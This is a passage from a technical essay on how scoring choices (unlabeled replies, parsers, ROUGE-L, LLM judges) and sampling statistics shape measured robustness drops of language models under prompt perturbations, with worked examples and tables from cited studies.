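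Evaluators handle these replies in different ways. *Probing Memes in LLMs* uses a judge with three verdicts, "Correct", "Incorrect" and "Not Attempted", and counts everything except "Correct" as wrong. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* records refusals as missing values, and *ABCD* substitutes a random answer.

How replies without a label are scored can determine whether measured accuracy drops. Suppose a model gives 864 right labels, 96 wrong ones and 40 replies without a label on 1,000 clean reviews. With typos added to the same reviews, the counts are 720, 80 and 200. Accuracy falls from 86.4% to 72% if replies without a label count as wrong, but stays at 90% if they are excluded.

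| Replies without a label | Clean | Perturbed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | 86.4% | 72.0% | 14.4 points |
| Left out | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 |
| Get a random label | 88.4% | 82.0% | 6.4 points |

Counting replies without a label as errors gives the best estimate of how often a user will get a correct label, since such replies are useless to anyone running a program that sorts reviews. But when the test is meant to measure how well the model understands reviews, Yu and colleagues consider it unreasonable to count an irrelevant reply as an error, because the test then also measures how well the model follows instructions. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues likewise call formatting an important ability that should not confound the measurement of other abilities.

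Leaving out replies without a usable label can distort the comparison, because the model may fail to answer mainly on difficult items. If it labels all 1,000 clean reviews and gets 900 right, then labels only 800 of the misspelt versions and gets 760 right, its accuracy among labelled reviews rises from 90% to 95%. Comparing only the reviews it labelled both times removes this effect, but those reviews are probably easier than average.

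Assigning random labels to unusable replies is hard to justify in a robustness test. It counts about half of them as correct when there are two labels and about a tenth when there are ten, so the size of the accuracy drop depends on the number of labels.

Reporting the three shares separately avoids the choice. In the example, the model labels 96% of clean reviews and 80% of misspelt ones, and about 90% of its labels are correct in both cases. A reader can calculate any of the scores in the table from these figures, and can see that the typos made the model give a label less often but left its labels about as accurate.

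That separation works only if the replies without a label really contain no answer. If the scorer failed to extract their answers, anywhere from none to all of them may be correct. True accuracy would then be between 86.4% and 90.4% on the clean reviews and between 72% and 92% on the misspelt ones, so it could have fallen by as much as 18.4 points or risen by as much as 5.6. Reading the 240 replies by hand would show how many are correct.

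How to handle a missing label also depends on why it is missing. A reply cut off at the token limit is little evidence about the model, and the evaluator should run it again with a higher limit. The same applies when the scorer reads only part of a reply. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) scores replies by whether the correct answer appears in the first 50 tokens, and finds this score generally lower than the one from an LLM judge. A perturbation that makes replies longer could push the answer past such a limit. A reply such as "mixed, but more negative than positive" contains an answer that an extraction model or a person can usually find. A reply that only asks a question is a failure if the review is clear, but not if a perturbation has made the review undecidable.

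Refusals can make a model look robust. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues found that Llama2-7b-Chat refused all 895 MMLU questions on moral scenarios. Their measure of bias towards particular answer positions was zero here, the best possible value, because the model gave no answers to measure. The accuracy drop would also be zero if refusals count as errors. First-token scoring hides these refusals because it assigns an answer to every question.

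Adding a label for "none of these" changes the task. When Wang and colleagues added "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know" to the four options of each question, the first-token choice changed on up to nearly 70% of questions for some models. Written answers changed much less for the Llama2 and Gemma models, and on about a quarter of questions for Mistral-7b. An evaluator who adds such labels has to include them in both the clean and the perturbed prompts.

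### Scores below guessing in PromptRobust

The clean scores in *PromptRobust* suggest that missing labels affected some of its best-known results. Zhu and colleagues dropped the models with the lowest clean scores before perturbing any prompts, but kept Vicuna and Llama 2. The table shows these two models' average clean accuracy and average PDR under all attacks. The guessing column assumes that all labels are equally common.

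| Dataset | Guessing | Vicuna, clean | Vicuna, PDR | Llama 2, clean | Llama 2, PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 50% | 21% | 83% | 90% | 24% |
| CoLA (grammar) | 50% | 35% | 81% | 75% | 38% |
| QQP (same question) | 50% | 25% | 51% | 23% | 59% |
| MRPC (same meaning) | 50% | 50% | 52% | 49% | 84% |
| MNLI (inference) | 33% | 13% | 67% | 57% | 32% |
| QNLI (inference) | 50% | 28% | 87% | 15% | 51% |
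| RTE (inference) | 50% | 30% | 78% | 48% | 68% |
| WNLI (inference) | 50% | 23% | 78% | 41% | 73% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 15% | 41% | 36% | 28% |

Vicuna scored 21% on SST-2, which has only two labels. Like the near-zero scores of Dolly and Cerebras-GPT on QQP, this is more likely due to replies without a readable label than to wrong judgements. If at least half of the replies with a readable label were correct, at most 42% of all replies had one.

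Vicuna's average PDR of 83% means that its perturbed accuracy was on average 17% of its clean accuracy. Since clean accuracy can't exceed 100%, average perturbed accuracy was at most 17%. Guessing would give about 50%, so most of Vicuna's errors under attack were probably missing or unreadable labels.

The results for Llama 2 fit this explanation. Its PDR was 24% to 38% on the four datasets where its clean accuracy was above guessing, and 51% to 84% on the other five. Flan-UL2 lost only 2% to 6% on those five and 3% to 13% on the other four, so the five were not harder under attack for every model. The scores can't show whether Llama 2 wrote no label or wrote one that the scorer missed. Either way, the PDRs for Vicuna and Llama 2 reflect how often the scorer could find a correct label more than how well the models understood the texts.

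Clean accuracy below the level of guessing is thus a useful warning that replies may be missing labels, but a model can score above that level and still omit many of them. For example, a model that is right about 90% of reviews but leaves the label out of 30% of its replies still scores 63%.

### When the correct answer is free text

Some tasks have no list of labels. The correct answer may be a phrase from a passage or a summary, and the scorer then has to compare two texts. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. In its balanced form, with L words in that series, m words in the reply and n in the correct answer,

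ROUGE-L = 2L/(m + n).

Suppose the question is what a reviewer thought of the acting and the correct answer is "The reviewer liked the acting". The wrong reply "The reviewer disliked the acting" shares four words with that answer and scores 0.8. The reply "Yes, every performance won praise" is right, but it shares no words with the answer and scores 0.

Long replies also lose points. If the correct answer is "Paris" and the reply is "The capital of France is Paris", the score is 2/7, or 0.29. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used ROUGE-L for answers taken from a passage, and for methods that return a score between 0 and 1, they counted an answer as correct if it scored at least about 0.5, so the reply about Paris would be wrong. They attribute losses without formatting failures to wordy answers, which probably explain much of the 29 points that Gemma-3 27B lost with almost no formatting failures.

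A PDR based on ROUGE-L can therefore rise just because a perturbation changes the style of the replies. Suppose the reference answer is "The reviewer liked the acting". If the model answers the clean question with exactly those words, it scores 1. If it answers a misspelt version with "Yes, the reviewer liked the acting very much", it scores 10/13, or 0.77, so the PDR is 23% even though both answers are correct.

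One alternative is to compare the model's two replies with each other. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both approaches to test methods of training language models to write summaries. Besides a PDR based on ROUGE-L, it measures how similar in meaning the summaries of the clean and perturbed texts are, and what proportion of the words differ. The table shows the results for T5-base on medical articles with typos and deleted words. Lower values are meant to indicate greater robustness. S²R² is the method the paper proposes.

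| Training method | Change in ROUGE-L | Difference in meaning | Difference in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3F | 13% | 0.66 | 72% |
| SMART | 5% | 0.64 | 68% |
| S²R² | 32% | 0.13 | 8% |

S²R² is the least robust of the three by ROUGE-L and by far the most robust by the other two measures. Li and colleagues suggest that a fall in ROUGE-L may partly reflect valid rewording. This is a fair point in general but less convincing here, because the wording of the S²R² summaries hardly changed. The table also gives only the size of the change in ROUGE-L, not whether the score rose or fell.

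Similarity between the two replies measures consistency, not correctness. A model that repeats the same wrong summary is perfectly consistent, and becomes less so if it corrects the mistake after a paraphrase. High similarity can also hide an important error. Li and colleagues warn that two long replies may be alike overall but differ in a number, a medical condition or the conclusion.

They combine their three measures in a single score,

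0.8 × difference in meaning + 0.1 × |PDR| + 0.1 × difference in words.

Only the PDR term, which has a weight of 0.1, uses the correct summary. Because this term takes an absolute value, a gain in ROUGE-L worsens the score as much as an equal loss. A model could get a perfect score of zero by writing the same irrelevant sentence for every article.

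## How much of the reported drop comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring errors account for much of the sensitivity to prompt wording reported in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, with twelve differently worded prompts for each set, and compared the usual automatic scores with those from an LLM judge.

### Twelve prompts and two kinds of scoring

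Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The other three were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The automatic method for the three multiple-choice question sets was log-likelihood scoring, which the researchers used only on the open models. For NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, they measured how many words the reply shared with the correct answer. For MATH, a program extracted the final answer and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct one. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, had no automatic method, so only the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored it.

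On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the judge scored the written answers, mean accuracy was 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so accuracy under log-likelihood scoring was no better than chance with the worst prompt, even though the written answers were about as accurate as with any other prompt.

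The wording of a prompt can also change which model comes out ahead. For each pair of prompts, Hua and colleagues ranked K models by accuracy and calculated Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd²/(K(K² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. With four models, a single swap between neighbours gives 0.8. The table shows the average over all pairs of prompts.

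| Question set | Automatic scoring | LLM judge, same models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | | | 0.81 |

The first two columns are the fair comparison because they cover the same models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the judge raised the correlation from 0.15 to 0.50. The further rise to 0.90 comes from adding the three closed models, probably because they are easy to tell apart from the open ones, and doesn't mean that any model became more stable.

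The multiple-choice results also compare two different outputs, rather than two scorers on the same output. Log-likelihood scoring uses the probabilities the model assigns to the options, not its written reply, and the most probable option often differs from the written answer. The results for Gemma 2 therefore show that its option probabilities depended much more on the prompt than its written answers did. This is a good reason not to measure robustness with those probabilities, but it doesn't show that a scorer marked correct replies as wrong.

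Both methods scored written replies on NarrativeQA and MATH. Counting shared words gave "Fifty years" a score of 0.5 when the correct answer was "50 years", and the judge made the rankings on NarrativeQA much more stable. On MATH the judge made almost no difference, because the program already accepted different ways of writing the same answer. A careful rule can evidently produce rankings as stable as a judge's when the correct answers have a precise form, as the label words of a classification task usually do.

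### What the twelve prompts left unchanged

The prompts varied the instruction and the format but not the question. For the multiple-choice sets, they changed the wording of the request, the option labels (such as "A:" or "Option 1") and the form of the reply. For SimpleQA, eleven of the twelve prompts only added an opening sentence, such as a request to think carefully, and the twelfth added nothing. None contained deliberate typos or words selected by a search to cause errors. The study therefore gives little evidence about how a classifier responds to misspelt reviews, or about the attacks on prompts in *PromptRobust*.

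Hua and colleagues' results support the suspicion that scoring accounts for some of the drop reported in *PromptRobust*. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, from the same family as the Llama 2 model whose clean scores in *PromptRobust* were often below guessing. Its accuracy averaged 37% under automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 14 points, and 56% under the judge, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Because this older model was more stable than its automatic scores suggested, they reject the explanation that the problem has gone away simply because models are newer.

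Average accuracy can stay stable even when the correctness of many individual answers changes. For each question set, three students marked one model's replies to 50 questions under all twelve prompts. Correctness differed between prompts on 27% of the questions overall, 12% for SimpleQA and 48% for GPQA Diamond.

Hua and colleagues take the 73% as evidence that wording has minimal impact on correctness. That is reasonable for average accuracy but not for worst-case accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 answered 14% of the sampled questions correctly under some prompts and incorrectly under others. If it was right about 90% of the time on this sample, as it was on the full set, its robust accuracy over the twelve prompts was between 77% and 86%.

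The study did not repeat identical prompts to check how much the results varied on their own. In the three sets where the students marked GPT-4.1-mini's answers, some of the changes may therefore have occurred even with identical prompts, as Atil and colleagues found with GPT-4o. The other three sets used Gemma 2, an open model, with settings that should give the same reply to the same prompt every time, and the results changed on 27% of its questions as well.

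### Parsers and reply formats

Other studies show more clearly how much a parser, the program that reads the answer from a written reply, can add to a drop. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports F1, a score that balances missed labels against false ones, for Llama 3.3 70B on text classification with five worked examples in the prompt. The model's actual loss was about 0.27, but a faulty parser subtracted another 0.53, so two-thirds of the apparent loss came from the scoring. With that parser, the model that did best without examples would have ranked last.

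In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) asked four models the same questions in five formats, including plain text and JSON. For each model, Mehta measured the range across formats in accuracy and in the share of replies that the parser could read.

| Model | Range of accuracy | Range of readable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76 points | 97 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 points | 74 points |
| Mistral 7B | 22 points | 28 points |
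| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2 points | 0.3 points |

When the prompt asked for JSON without extra formatting, Phi-4 started 85% of its replies with a code-block marker. The parser could read only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Across all models, tasks and formats, a 10-point fall in the share of readable replies went with a fall of about 8 points in accuracy. Accuracy would fall by roughly that much if most of the unread replies were correct.

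Some of these replies, however, may not have contained an answer. Mehta limited replies to 24 tokens, and one of the five formats asked for reasoning before the answer, so many replies in that format could have reached the limit before giving one. Phi-4 also did not follow an explicit format instruction, which is a fault for anyone who needs JSON but a different fault from misunderstanding the question.

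A parser can fail on more of a model's replies simply because the questions are harder. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that the parser failed on 8% of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's replies to ARC-Challenge and 47% of its replies to MMLU-Pro. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, failures rose from 0.1% on ARC-Challenge to 21% on GPQA. A perturbation that makes a review harder to follow might have a similar but smaller effect. Part of the drop caused by scoring would then depend on how well the model coped with the text.

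With clear labels, the choice of scorer usually matters little. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) had models classify pairs of code samples as vulnerable or not, and counted a pair as correct only if both labels were right. A parser and three LLM judges scored the same replies. Switching from the parser to a judge changed a model's score by a median of 0.1 percentage points, but the choice of scorer made a difference of 3 to 10 points for three reply formats.

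The exceptions went in both directions. One modified version of gpt-oss-20b wrote "vulnerable" for both halves of 99% of pairs. It scored 0.6% with the parser but 16% to 18% with the judges, which often assigned a different label from the verdict it had written. One judge lowered GPT-5.2's score from 11.1% to 6.4%. The judges also assigned a label to more than 99% of about 5,200 replies that had no line stating the verdict, so relying on them can hide failures that an evaluator wants to count.

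### Synonyms in the questions

Drops also occur when the questions themselves change. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on three sets of questions, each in its original form and in two altered forms. The sets were MMLU, SQuAD, which asks for a phrase from a passage, and AMEGA, which asks open questions about medical cases. A version of Llama 3.3 70B produced one altered form by replacing words with synonyms and the other by changing the sentence structure, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones.

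The table shows the average drop under each scorer. The AMEGA scores, originally out of 50, are rescaled to 100, and two of the SQuAD rows average the results for individual models.

| Question set and scorer | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exact match with the right option | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| SQuAD, exact match with the right phrase | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| SQuAD, shared words (F1) | 3.4 | 2.7 |
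| SQuAD, similarity in meaning | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| AMEGA, language model with a list of criteria | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The three SQuAD rows give different scores for the same replies. When the replies are scored by similarity instead of exact match, the drop from synonyms is less than half as large, and barely larger than the drop from changes in sentence structure. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on particular words than on grammar. For SQuAD, how strong the evidence for this looks depends largely on the scorer.

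Misread answers don't explain the whole difference between 4.2 and 1.8 points. The 1.8-point drop is smaller partly because scoring by similarity is more generous. A wrong phrase can still earn partial credit, and the average clean score was 92 by similarity compared with 73 by exact match.

The study's largest drop occurred on multiple-choice questions, where the reply can be a single letter, so strict matching of free text can't be its main cause. Scores also fell on AMEGA, where a language model did the grading. But the three sets differ in subject and in what the synonyms changed, as well as in answer format, so comparing them can't show how much the format matters. A cleaner test would ask the same questions, with the same perturbations, in both multiple-choice and free-text form.

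The synonyms probably caused part of the MMLU drop. The rewriting instructions protected the correct phrase in SQuAD, but the rewriting also changed the answer options in MMLU. One question asks which approach expresses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", is the established name of his theory, but it was changed to "Ladder of necessities". Another option, "Goal-setting", became "Objective-establishing".

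The label, option D, is still correct, but a student who knew the theory by name might hesitate too. Technical terms were supposed to stay the same under the rewriting instructions. Kostić and colleagues relied on such instructions and on grammatical rules to preserve meaning, and they report no human check. *Brittlebench* (2026) had human and model raters compare samples of its perturbed questions with the originals. Without human accuracy on the altered MMLU questions, we can't tell how much of the 7.7 points reflects a weakness of the models.

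The choice of formula also affects one of the study's main conclusions. On MMLU, larger models lost more points to synonyms, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and drop. The smallest models had little to lose, however. Gemma 3 270M scored 13.3% on the original questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, which again suggests missing labels. Dividing the drop by the accuracy above guessing can reverse the order:

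| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop | Chance-adjusted drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 points | 16% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 86.1% | 9.7 points | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 points | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 points | 21% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 points | 20% |

By this measure, the two large models were slightly more robust than the three small ones.

### How stable the judge is

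Replacing a rigid parser with a judge helps only if the judge's mistakes don't depend on the perturbation. The judge must first give the same verdict each time it reads the same text. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini which of two replies was better, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that task. At temperature zero, the figure was 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

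These rates are probably higher than they would be for marking answers as correct or incorrect. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of replies of similar quality, and about half the tasks accounted for nearly all the disagreement. The order of the two replies also varied at random from trial to trial, so some of the changes may reflect a preference for whichever reply came first.

A judge's verdicts also depend on the wording of its instructions. In a smaller test by Yagubyan, a reworded instruction changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, studied this on a larger scale, with 25 judges and 880 items. One pair of instructions asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both with a yes-or-no answer. Each judge also received each instruction a second time, unchanged, and the measure was

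agreement between the two wordings − agreement between two identical queries.

This applies the repeated-query control to the scorer. Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points for judging whether a statement is true, 4.5 for choosing the better reply, 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage and 18.1 for rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Merging the five coherence ratings into high and low reduced the drop from 18.1 to 7.4 points, which is a good reason to ask a judge to choose between two options.

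The subtraction can make an erratic judge look stable, because if its answers to identical queries often differ, changing the instruction can't lower agreement much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded results where agreement on identical queries was below 90%. They did not have people confirm that the paired instructions ask for the same judgement, so some of the differences could be reasonable responses to slightly different questions.

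They present their results partly as a reply to Hua and colleagues, whose argument depends on the judge. The reply does little to weaken the twelve-prompt comparison. Hua and colleagues kept the judge's instruction the same for all twelve prompts, so its wording could not produce differences between them. Their judge was also given the correct answer, which makes the task easier than deciding unaided whether a statement is true. Cohen's kappa between its verdicts and the students' majority marks was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. On NarrativeQA it was 0.67, but the students agreed with one another to about the same extent.

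The judge nevertheless appears to have affected their own results. They also scored ARC-Challenge with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and for six of the seven models this changed the standard deviation across prompts by no more than 0.2 points. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the standard deviation was 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own replies and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Most of the sensitivity measured for that model in the main experiment may therefore have come from the scoring.

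### When perturbed text reaches the judge

In a test with misspelt reviews, the judge may also read the typos, either in the review or in a reply that copies from it. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, measured the effect of noise in the text that a judge assesses. They gave four judges 3,822 replies to questions about two people, such as which of two workers lacked stamina when one was exhausted by noon. Each judge decided whether a reply supported the first person, the second or neither.

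They then added typos, informal spellings and missing punctuation at a level close to that in real messages. This changed 1.8% of verdicts for Gemma 4 12B, 2.1% for GPT-5.4, 6.3% for Qwen3 8B and 12.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most changes went from "neither" to one of the two people, by a factor of up to 120 in some conditions.

Changes in one direction are worse for a robustness test than random ones because they don't cancel out. If a judge assigns labels to noisy replies that contain none, the model will seem to choose a label more often on perturbed text than it does, and some of the assigned labels will happen to be correct. The noise in this study was in the replies themselves, though, and a model usually writes clean sentences even about a misspelt review. How much typos in the question alone affect a judge remains to be measured.

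An evaluator can avoid that problem by always giving the judge the original question. The reply is then the only part of the judge's input that changes, but it may refer to altered wording that the judge can't see. If a model answers the altered Maslow question with "Ladder of necessities", the judge has to match this with "Hierarchy of needs". The judge should therefore also see the correct answer in its altered form. For classification, it is simpler to give the judge only the reply and the list of labels, ask which label the reply states, and have a program compare that label with the correct one.

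Before using a judge, the evaluator can test it with edited replies. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes edits that should change the verdict, such as reversing the answer, and edits that should not, such as a paraphrase or a new layout. A judge that accepts every reply would fail the first kind of test but pass the second.

### Scoring the same replies twice

An evaluator can separate the scorer's share of a drop from the model's by saving every reply, scoring each one in two ways, and having people check a sample of both the clean and the perturbed replies. Suppose a pattern-matching program and an LLM judge score a model's replies to 1,000 reviews without typos, then its replies to the same 1,000 reviews with typos. People read every reply on which the two scorers disagree. The figures in brackets in the table show how many replies people find correct.

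| Marked correct by | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Both scorers | 870 | 750 |
| The judge only | 30 (27) | 110 (88) |
| The pattern only | 10 (2) | 10 (2) |
| Neither | 90 | 130 |

The pattern gives accuracies of 88% and 76%, a drop of 12 points, while the judge gives 90% and 86%, a drop of 4 points. If both scorers are right whenever they agree, the true number of correct replies is 870 + 27 + 2 = 899 before perturbation and 750 + 88 + 2 = 840 after, so the true drop is 5.9 points. The drop measured by the pattern is therefore about twice the true one, and the drop measured by the judge is about a third too small.

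The judge understated the drop because it was more lenient with replies to perturbed reviews. It accepted 22 of the 160 wrong replies to those reviews (14%), but only 3 of the 101 wrong replies to clean ones (3%). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such error rates, estimated from replies that people have also marked, to correct a judge's score. If a single set of rates were estimated from clean and perturbed replies combined, the corrected drop in this example would be 4.4 points, still well short of 5.9. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the same problem arises when comparing two models, because a correction that suits one may not suit the other.

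Scorers can agree on a wrong mark, so people should also read a random sample of the replies on which the scorers agree. If 2 out of 100 such replies to perturbed reviews have the wrong mark, about 18 of the 880 probably do. The readers also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that an evaluator who treats the readers' marks as the truth is measuring the judge's agreement with people, not its accuracy. If the readers' error rates are known, and their mistakes are independent of the judge's, the evaluator can correct for the readers' mistakes.

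When a perturbation is invalid, meaning that it changes the review's correct label, both scorers will usually agree and be wrong, because each compares the reply with the original label. The readers should therefore judge separately which label the reply states and which label is right for the changed review, ideally without knowing the scorers' verdicts. The first judgment reveals the scorer's errors, and the second reveals invalid perturbations. A repeated-query control then shows how much of the remaining drop could be due to chance.

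## Estimating the drop from a finite sample

A measured drop depends by chance on which reviews are in the test set and on how the model happens to answer them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two sources of variation data noise and prediction noise. Their variances add up to the total:

total variance = variance of the expected score between items + average variance of the score within an item.

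Some evaluators run a test several times on the same reviews and report the spread of the scores as the margin of error. This spread includes the randomness in the model's answers but not the variation from the choice of reviews. A model that always gave the same answers would have a spread of zero on 100 reviews, even though another 100 reviews might give quite a different drop.

### Comparing answers item by item

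In the table of 1,000 reviews, 90 answers went from right to wrong after someone added typos and 30 went from wrong to right. Score each loss as 1, each gain as −1 and every other review as 0. The average is the drop, 0.06. With b losses and c gains among n reviews, its standard error is

√[ ((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n ] = √[ (0.12 − 0.0036)/1,000 ] = 0.0108,

or about 1.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the drop is 6.0 ± 2.1 points.

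An evaluator who has only the two accuracies, C and P, must treat them as coming from separate sets of reviews. The standard error is then

√[ (C(1 − C) + P(1 − P))/n ] = √[ (0.09 + 0.1344)/1,000 ] = 0.0150,

and the interval widens to ± 2.9 points. This unpaired calculation allows for the chance that one set of reviews was easier than the other, which can't happen when both sets are the same reviews. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain from pairing "free", since it needs no new data. In 40 comparisons between language models, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that the unpaired formula asked for a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

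The width of the paired interval depends on the number of flips. For the same fall from 90% to 84%, the interval would be ±1.5 points with 60 losses and no gains, and ±3.1 points with 160 losses and 100 gains.

McNemar's test uses only the flips. If typos made no difference to accuracy, each of the 120 flips would be equally likely to go either way. We would expect 60 losses, with a standard deviation of √120/2, or about 5.5. The actual 90 is 5.5 standard deviations too many. The test statistic is the square of that number,

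(b − c)²/(b + c) = 60²/120 = 30.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in 5% of tests and a value of 30 or more in fewer than one in ten million.

With few flips, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution is safer. Kotawala tried five versions of the paired test on simulated data, and all had false-alarm rates within 1.1 points of the intended 5%. They can still disagree near the threshold. For a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions, McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054. Basing a conclusion on which side of 0.05 such a result falls would be unwise.

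### Ten versions of one review

Suppose an evaluator makes ten misspelt versions of each of 100 reviews. This gives 1,000 comparisons but much less information than 1,000 different reviews would, because versions of the same review tend to get similar results. The classifier may label a blunt review correctly whatever the typo, but mislabel most versions of an ironic one. All ten comparisons for a review also share one clean answer, so if the classifier got that answer right by luck, the measured drop is too large in all ten.

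If the differences for two versions of the same review have a correlation of ρ, and each review has m versions, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten versions and a correlation of 0.3 the factor is 3.7, so the 1,000 comparisons are worth about 270 independent ones.

Miller gives figures for a similar case, the mathematics test MGSM, which has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points for one model's accuracy, while treating each problem as a cluster gave 1.62. That ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between the scores on two translations of a problem. For DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the one that assumes independence.

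The simplest remedy is to average the differences for each review first, then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. Another is the bootstrap, in which a program draws 100 reviews at random with replacement, calculates the drop and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The program must draw each review together with all its versions, as Ackerman and colleagues did, because if it drew answers singly, some perturbed versions would have no original to compare with. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) likewise resamples whole questions, each with six paraphrases.

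Items can also form larger clusters. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as clusters when comparing models. For one pair of models 6.6 points apart, this raised the number of questions needed to detect the gap from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains. The increase was so large because the gap came mostly from certain subjects. Fourteen clusters are too few for a precise estimate, but clustering could also raise the number of items needed in a test set made up of reviews of a handful of films.

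### A sample of instructions

When the perturbation rewords the instruction, an interval calculated from the reviews only estimates how large the drop would be for that same rewording on other reviews. A claim about rewording in general requires a sample of instructions, and many studies have only about a dozen.

Suppose twelve rewordings of the instruction lower accuracy by 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points between them. The standard error is 8/√12, or 2.3 points. With a sample of twelve, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.20 instead of 1.96, so the interval is 6 ± 5.1 points. Using ten times as many reviews would hardly narrow it, unless much of the variation between rewordings came from having too few reviews.

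For the twelve prompts in the study by Hua and colleagues, the interval around Gemma 2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge depends heavily on the scoring method. It is about ±18 points under log-likelihood scoring, where the standard deviation is 28 points, and ±0.3 points under the judge, where the standard deviation is 0.5. Both intervals assume that the prompts are a random sample of the wordings people might use, which a researcher's own list only approximates. Prompts found by searching for errors are not such a sample, so an interval calculated from them can't be used to estimate accuracy on ordinary rewordings.

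### Intervals for the performance drop rate

The PDR is 1 − R, where R = P/C, and both accuracies in the ratio vary by chance. If cᵢ and pᵢ are the clean and perturbed scores of item i, an approximate standard error is

(1/C) √[ mean of (pᵢ − R cᵢ)² / n ].

For the 1,000 reviews this is 1.2 percentage points, so the PDR is 6.7% ± 2.3.

Dividing by C makes the PDR's interval wide when clean accuracy is low. Suppose a model gets 90 of 1,000 reviews right before the typos and 84 after, with 30 losses and 24 gains. The PDR is again 6.7%, but its interval is now ± 15.5 points, so the true value could be anywhere from a 9% gain to a 22% loss. The absolute drop is 0.6 ± 1.4 points, a narrower interval than in the first example because fewer answers flipped.

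At such low accuracies the formula becomes unreliable because the true interval is lopsided. A bootstrap works better if it recalculates both accuracies from each set of resampled items and then computes the PDR from them. Averaging a separate PDR for each item would bring back the undefined values.

### The same text, a different answer

Prediction noise can remain at temperature zero, though many evaluators assume it disappears. Atil and colleagues found it in ten repeated runs at that setting with a fixed random seed. On some of their eight tasks, a model's best run was 5 to 15 points more accurate than its worst. The table shows the share of questions on which all ten replies had exactly the same wording, and the share on which all ten gave the same answer. The prompts included a few worked examples.

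| Task | Options | GPT-4o, same wording | GPT-4o, same answer | Mixtral 8x7B, same wording | Mixtral 8x7B, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a path end where it began? | 2 | 46% | 99.6% | 50% | 85% |
| Order of three objects | 3 | 37% | 99.6% | 16% | 75% |
| Shape drawn by a piece of code | 10 | 0% | 63% | 2% | 12% |
| College mathematics | 4 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 7% |

Changes in wording alone affect the estimated drop only if the scorer misreads some versions. Answers changed more often when a model's replies were longer, so the answers of classifiers that write only a label may change less often.

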